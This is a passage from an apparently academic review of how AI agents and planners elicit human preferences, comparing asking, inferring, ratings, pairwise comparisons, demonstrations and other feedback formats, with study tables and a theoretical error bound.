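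*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) applies the same idea to digital assistants, with 4,695 test cases based on users' past requests. If someone has repeatedly chosen affordable options but never booked a flight, the assistant should infer that they want economy class. The assistant then doesn't have to ask, but the inference could be wrong if, for example, an employer is paying for the flight.

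Asking does not reliably correct wrong inferences either. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave language models part of a user's goal and the plan the user expected, and told them to work out the rest of the goal. None of the models asked questions unless instructed to. In Blocks World, asking questions helped Gemma-4-26B name the complete goal in 42% of problems, up from 13%. But averaged over five planning domains, it raised Gemma's success rate only from 18% to 24%, and lowered Qwen3.5-27B's from 29% to 24%. After reading the answers, both models more often added goals the user did not have. Another language model played the user and sometimes gave false or confusing answers, so the results may understate the value of asking a person.

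### Preferences that people form while planning

These tests all assume that the preference already exists. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that people often need help to form one. They divide preferences into three types. For example, a shopper can usually state a price limit when asked, may need to see examples before choosing a style, and may need an explanation before choosing between two unfamiliar fabrics.

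In one study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference or request examples or an explanation. Everyone requested help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Nobody was asked the same question again without help, so it is unclear how much the help contributed. The type of help people requested also varied for every feature except gender, so an agent cannot use a fixed list of what to ask and what to show.

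Saracay and colleagues then built simulated shoppers who begin with few preferences and acquire more as the agent helps them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94% of the time when it had all the preferences at the start. When it talked to these shoppers for five turns instead, they ended up with the right product only 28% of the time. Sometimes the model recommended the right product, but the shopper did not know enough to recognise it.

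*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains models to offer varied options while a user's wishes are unclear and to refine one option once they become clearer. In a study with 75 people, conversations with these models were more efficient and more satisfying than conversations with the alternatives. The study provides more direct evidence about real users than ReSHAPE does, but it does not isolate the effect of showing options.

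Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*. They found that preferences came from the travellers themselves, from what the destination offered, and from how the parts of a plan fitted together, which suggests why no single approach is enough. One traveller decided to look for autumn leaves in Japan after seeing a picture of red maples. Another told an AI tool that he liked museums, then objected when it put four museum visits into three days. He could hardly have stated a limit on museums before he saw the itinerary.

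The travel agents asked clients questions, showed them options or inferred their preferences, depending on the situation. Clients often ignored intake forms, so one agent asked about memorable moments on earlier trips. A client who described a special meal in Paris probably cared about food. Another agent responded to an interest in hiking by asking whether the client meant paved paths or mountain trails. Agents also used old itineraries to show clients what was possible, and questioned plans that could not work, such as a four-day trip to the Maldives. ReSHAPE's agents could not question a user's plans in this way because the simulated user's preferences never change.

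The AI tools in the interviews did much less of this, but they were the summer 2024 versions of Gemini and Tripadvisor's tools, and each traveller used each one for only about half an hour. The findings about people will probably hold for longer than those about the tools, even though the sample was small. Some travellers also left decisions open on purpose. After long waits for restaurants on an earlier trip, one woman planned to choose where to eat once she arrived and could see what was available.

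## How preferences compare with other forms of advice

In their review of earlier work, Das and colleagues write that "preferences have shown to be a good choice for specifying expert knowledge". Their own experiments do not test this claim, because every planner they ran received either preferences or no advice. A proper test would vary only the format of the advice, and none of the main studies of preference advice quite does this.

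| Study | Setting | Who supplied the advice | Compared with | Did only the format vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maclin and colleagues (Pref-KBKR) | Simulated football | Probably the researchers | Numerical advice; no advice | No, the two kinds of advice covered different situations |
| Kunapuli and colleagues | Four simulated domains | Probably the researchers | No advice; preferences about actions, states and rewards | No, the content and weight of the advice also varied |
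| Odom and Natarajan (ADVISE) | Three simulated domains | A program | No advice; other ways of choosing questions | No, all the advice was preferences |
| Kim, Banks and Shah | Two planning competition problems | 36 people, mostly students | No advice | No, all the advice was preferences |
| Das and colleagues (PGPlanner) | 12 planning domains | The person who ran the experiments | No advice; preferences given upfront or at random moments | No, all the advice was preferences |
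| Zhang and colleagues (ReSHAPE) | Travel planning | A simulated user | Answers about single attributes; reactions to one plan or to pairs | Nearly, but the agent could not ask about trade-offs |

Most of these experiments show that preferences are better than no advice, but not that they are better than other forms of advice. A form of advice could be a good choice because experts find it easy to give, they make few mistakes in it, each answer teaches the program a lot, or the agent performs better in the end. These advantages don't always go together. For example, a button marked "wrong" is easy to press, but pressing it doesn't show the agent what to do instead. The best evidence on each of these advantages comes from studies of crowdsourcing and of people training simulated agents.

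### Comparing and scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments, each with 100 participants, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to give each item a number or to choose the item with the larger number from each pair. In one task, some people estimated the distances between American cities and others picked the longer of two distances. To count errors the same way for both groups, the researchers turned the first group's numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive numbers was higher.

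| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
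| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate than scoring in every task. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so "errors" in those tasks means how often people disagreed with one another. For distances, the order implied by people's scores was barely better than chance.

People make different kinds of error when they score things than when they compare them, probably because they can compare two things without first scoring each one. For example, someone with no idea how far Boston is from Miami still knows that it is further than Boston is from New York. A score therefore doesn't necessarily contain everything a comparison does, even though scores can be put in order and can't be recovered from that order. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that the argument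 for scores being more informative assumes that people make the same kind of error in both formats.

The times in the table make comparing look faster than it was, because the people who compared gave half as many answers. Ten taglines, for example, make ten scores but only five comparisons. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reanalyses data from six of the tasks, reports 500 tagline comparisons for 100 people, or five each. Per answer, comparing distances took about 10 seconds and estimating one took 19. But comparing two taglines took longer than scoring one, about 50 seconds against 34, because people had to read both before choosing.

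The same issue affects comparisons of an agent's behaviour. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 non-experts trained simulated robots by judging video clips of one to two seconds. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order. They gave 14.0 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. They also found comparing more demanding and felt less successful at it, though they liked the two formats equally.

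Participants watched more clips a minute when comparing them (17.4) than when rating them (14), but their comparisons gave the program less information. Each comparison required watching two clips, and a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, the same as a choice between "good" and "bad". Comparisons could therefore supply up to 8.7 bits a minute, and ratings up to 14.

Which format is easier therefore depends on what the expert has to look at. An expert who compares braking with accelerating at a yellow light has to understand only one situation. This may be why comparing actions seems easy, but none of these experiments tested this explanation.

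### Recommending an action or judging it afterwards

Experts can advise on an action before or after the agent takes it. A preference statement normally comes before. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of advice with 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning. The task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build enough momentum to climb out. Ten students recommended left or right for the next move, and the other ten said whether the last move had been correct. The researchers explained the best strategy to everyone, and the students could stop whenever they liked.

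Students who recommended moves gave advice on more than twice as many steps ($p=0.037$), and their advice was almost twice as accurate ($p<0.001$). They also used almost twice the share of their opportunities to give advice ($p=0.11$). This last difference is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they set the threshold at 0.1146, which is exactly the $p$-value of the weakest result they accept.

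The difference in accuracy is too large to be chance, but it may be due mostly to timing rather than people's judgement. The students had about half a second to respond to each move. Advice of "left" that arrives one move late is probably still correct, because the best direction rarely changes from one move to the next, but the program applies a late "wrong" to a different move, which may have been right. Bignold and colleagues suggest this explanation, which fits their finding that recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes. A planner like PGPlanner, which waits for the expert's answer, would not have this problem with either format.

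In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) had 24 people aged 18 to 62 use their voices to train two agents to rescue an injured person from a building with a radiation leak. People directed one agent by saying "up", "down", "left" or "right". They praised or criticised the other agent's moves in their own words, and it learned from this feedback using Policy Shaping, Griffith and colleagues' method. Half of the participants started with each agent.

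The agent that took directions earned more reward and needed less training time ($p<0.001$ for both), and people found it less frustrating ($p=0.005$). The number of instructions did not differ significantly between the two agents.

However, the agents also used the advice differently. The one that took directions kept moving the same way for several steps after each instruction, and repeated the move whenever it returned to the same place. The Policy Shaping agent applied each comment to only one action. In a simulation, "down" and "right" were enough for the first agent to finish the task in ten moves every time, because each instruction lasted five moves. The experiment therefore shows that people preferred one whole system to another, and some of the difference would probably disappear if both agents used each piece of advice equally well.

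Krening and Feigh attribute the frustration to people feeling powerless and wanting the agent to act on their instructions at once. They had earlier found that an agent that followed advice only some of the time was more frustrating because it seemed to ignore people. The same problem could arise with preference advice, because most preference learners can overrule it. An expert who sees this happen may stop giving advice.

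### How much an answer teaches

A comparison gives a program at most one bit, while a score out of 100 can give more than six. Shah and colleagues work out when the greater accuracy of comparisons makes up for this. They assume that each of $d$ items has a hidden quality. A score equals the quality plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison depends on the difference between two qualities plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_o$. If the program spreads $n$ answers evenly, the best method for scores has an expected squared error per item of

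$$\frac{d\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

in the worst case. For comparisons, the worst-case error $E$ lies between two limits:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}\;\le\;E\;\le\;\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here $\kappa=\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,[1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)]$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $B$ limits how far any item's quality can be from the average.

All these expressions contain $d/n$, so collecting more answers doesn't change whether comparing or scoring is better. That depends on how noisy the answers are and how much the items vary. But the limits are too far apart to show which is better in most cases. Since $\kappa$ is at most 1/4, the theorem guarantees that comparing is better only if $\sigma_o$ is less than about a ninth of $\sigma_c$, and usually $\sigma_o$ would have to be much smaller. It guarantees that scoring is better only if $\sigma_o$ is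 more than about 70 times $\sigma_c$.

Shah and colleagues therefore also tested this on their data. They repeatedly estimated the true values from the answers of five people who gave scores and, separately, from those of five who made comparisons. Because comparisons don't reveal the scale, the researchers rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the squared errors. Comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances, from 0.330 to 0.168, and reduced it for piano notes from 0.508 to 0.444. For spelling mistakes, where comparing had been only slightly more accurate, scores gave a marginally lower error (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons put the items in a more accurate order in all three tasks.

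They advise trying both formats on a few questions with known answers before choosing one. This would be practical for expert advice about planning, since a planner can solve small problems exactly and check the expert's answers against the solutions.

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023), a theoretical analysis of learning to choose actions, also finds that whether comparisons work better than ratings depends on people's errors. Comparisons lead to better choices when people's ratings are extremely biased, but they have no provable advantage when ratings and comparisons are equally biased and uncertain.

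Counting bits per answer also understates how much a program can learn from ratings, because the program can compare each rating with all the others. If someone sorts 100 trajectories evenly into five grades, the grades imply an order for 4,000 pairs. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that trains a reward model this way. R4 repeatedly picks one trajectory from each grade and adjusts the reward until it ranks them correctly. It uses only the order of the ratings, so no one has to specify how much better "good" is than "neutral".

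An expert's preference statement amounts to rating each action as good or bad in one situation. If the expert lists eight preferred actions and eight to avoid, those 16 judgements imply 64 comparisons, because each preferred action ranks above each avoided one. The criticism that a comparison provides only one bit of information therefore applies less to these statements than to a choice between two videos.

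Demonstrations imply even more comparisons if the demonstrator is competent. Someone who shows the best route across the ten-by-ten grid shows that it is at least as good as the 1,462,562 other routes between the same corners. But the demonstration doesn't show how those other routes compare with each other, or whether one starting point is better than another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do, because they can rank any two trajectories. Comparisons also leave less ambiguity than corrections, which only compare the agent's trajectory with an improved one from the same starting point. These results assume unlimited feedback without mistakes, so demonstrations could still teach more when there is time for only 20 answers.

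### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking's most important omission is how much better one option is than another. Suppose a builder prefers trenches to piles and slate to tiles, but the budget allows only one of the preferred options. If piles would crack the walls and tiles would only look dull, trenches are clearly the better choice, but the two preferences don't include these consequences. PGPlanner would give the preferences equal weight, because each changes a method's score by 1.

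A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the options is good. White and colleagues point out that a person who compares two clips cannot answer "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" Preference statements as Kunapuli and colleagues define them have the same limitation, because neither the preferred set nor the avoided set may be empty. If piles and a slab would both sink into a marsh, a builder could rate each "bad" but could not put both in the avoided set without naming something better.

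How strongly an expert prefers one action to another matters when preferences conflict, when an action might turn out well or badly, or when the agent has to weigh the advice against other evidence. For example, departing from the advice might risk a slightly longer route or a crash, and the agent should take that difference into account. Strength doesn't matter if the agent only has to choose the best action and the expert has already identified it.

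One remedy is to ask people how strongly they prefer one behaviour to another. Kharyal and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Wilde and colleagues in which people answered on a scale from strongly preferring one behaviour to strongly preferring the other. The system learned the reward better from these answers than from plain choices. But a scale brings back a problem that plain choices avoid, because one person's "strongly" may be another's "slightly".

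A program can also measure the strength of a preference with plain comparisons if it varies the options, as the standard gamble does with probabilities. If the robot's owner would accept five extra moves to avoid the rug but not ten, avoiding it is worth between five and ten moves. This takes several questions per preference instead of one.

People may not want to give precise strengths even when they can. In a study for *PrioriTouch* (2025), a robot arm touched 11 people on the arm or abdomen, and they tried giving it descriptive feedback and using controls to set magnitudes. Ten preferred descriptive feedback, which also required significantly less mental effort. Free-form language could convey strengths and reasons as well, but the amount people say varies widely, from 4 to 226 words in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis.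 Someone who gives only four words may still have to tell the program how much the preference matters.

### Which format trains better agents

In White and colleagues' study, seven people trained a simulated cheetah to run and another seven trained a swimmer. The cheetahs did about equally well with ratings and comparisons, while the swimmers did better with ratings. The advantage of ratings looks clearer when only the three best participants for each task are included, but choosing participants by their results makes this weak evidence. The other six people taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Both formats worked, and the researchers thought the best backflip from ratings looked more like what they wanted. Ratings and comparisons also needed different training objectives, so the format was not the only difference.

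Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with three preference-based methods and the earlier rating method on six simulated robot tasks. They gave each method the same number of answers, which a program generated from the true reward. R4 learned significantly faster than the others in three tasks and reached significantly higher final rewards in four. It also had its own rules for when to ask and which behaviour to show. The researchers removed these rules in three tasks, and R4 did about as well without them in two, so the rules probably don't explain most of its advantage.

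Eight people also provided R4 with 100 ratings per task. They reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they did not try comparisons, so this doesn't show that ratings are easier than comparisons. They used between 4 and 12 grades and often gave different grades to behaviour that earned similar rewards. The simulated ratings had none of this variation, but agents trained on them did only slightly better than agents trained on the human ratings.

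Tests with real people are still too rare. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024 that found researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves. Krening and Feigh's simulations show how a simulated adviser can mislead. Their program gave directions at random on 20% of moves. When each direction lasted five moves, the agent kept walking into walls and learned a worse policy than when each lasted one move. A person would have seen the agent hit a wall and told it to turn.

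The broadest comparison, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), is entirely simulated. It compares agents trained on six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Four kinds apply to stretches of behaviour: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two apply to groups of similar states and actions. A description gives a group's average reward, and a descriptive preference indicates which of two groups has the higher reward.

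Metz and colleagues found that other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons of behaviour in every environment. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best in the swimming task. They conclude that the results challenge "the presumed superiority of comparative feedback".

The result for descriptive preferences is more encouraging for expert advice than that conclusion suggests. A descriptive preference covers many situations at once, like a preference statement with a broad IF part. Descriptions did as well as descriptive preferences, but a person would have to supply a number for each of up to 10,000 groups, which is close to writing the reward function by hand.

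The experiment used the same number of examples for each kind of feedback, but 10,000 demonstrations of 50 steps each would take people far more effort than 10,000 choices between two clips. The researchers also added comparable levels of noise to every format, and descriptions were more robust to it than ratings and comparisons were. But Shah and colleagues' participants made far more mistakes in some formats than in others, so the ranking of formats could change with real advisers.

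Metz and colleagues also averaged all six learned rewards. The combined reward matched the best single kind of feedback in one running task, but in a walking task it did no better than the six did on average. Someone who collects several kinds of advice therefore still has to find out which ones suit the task.
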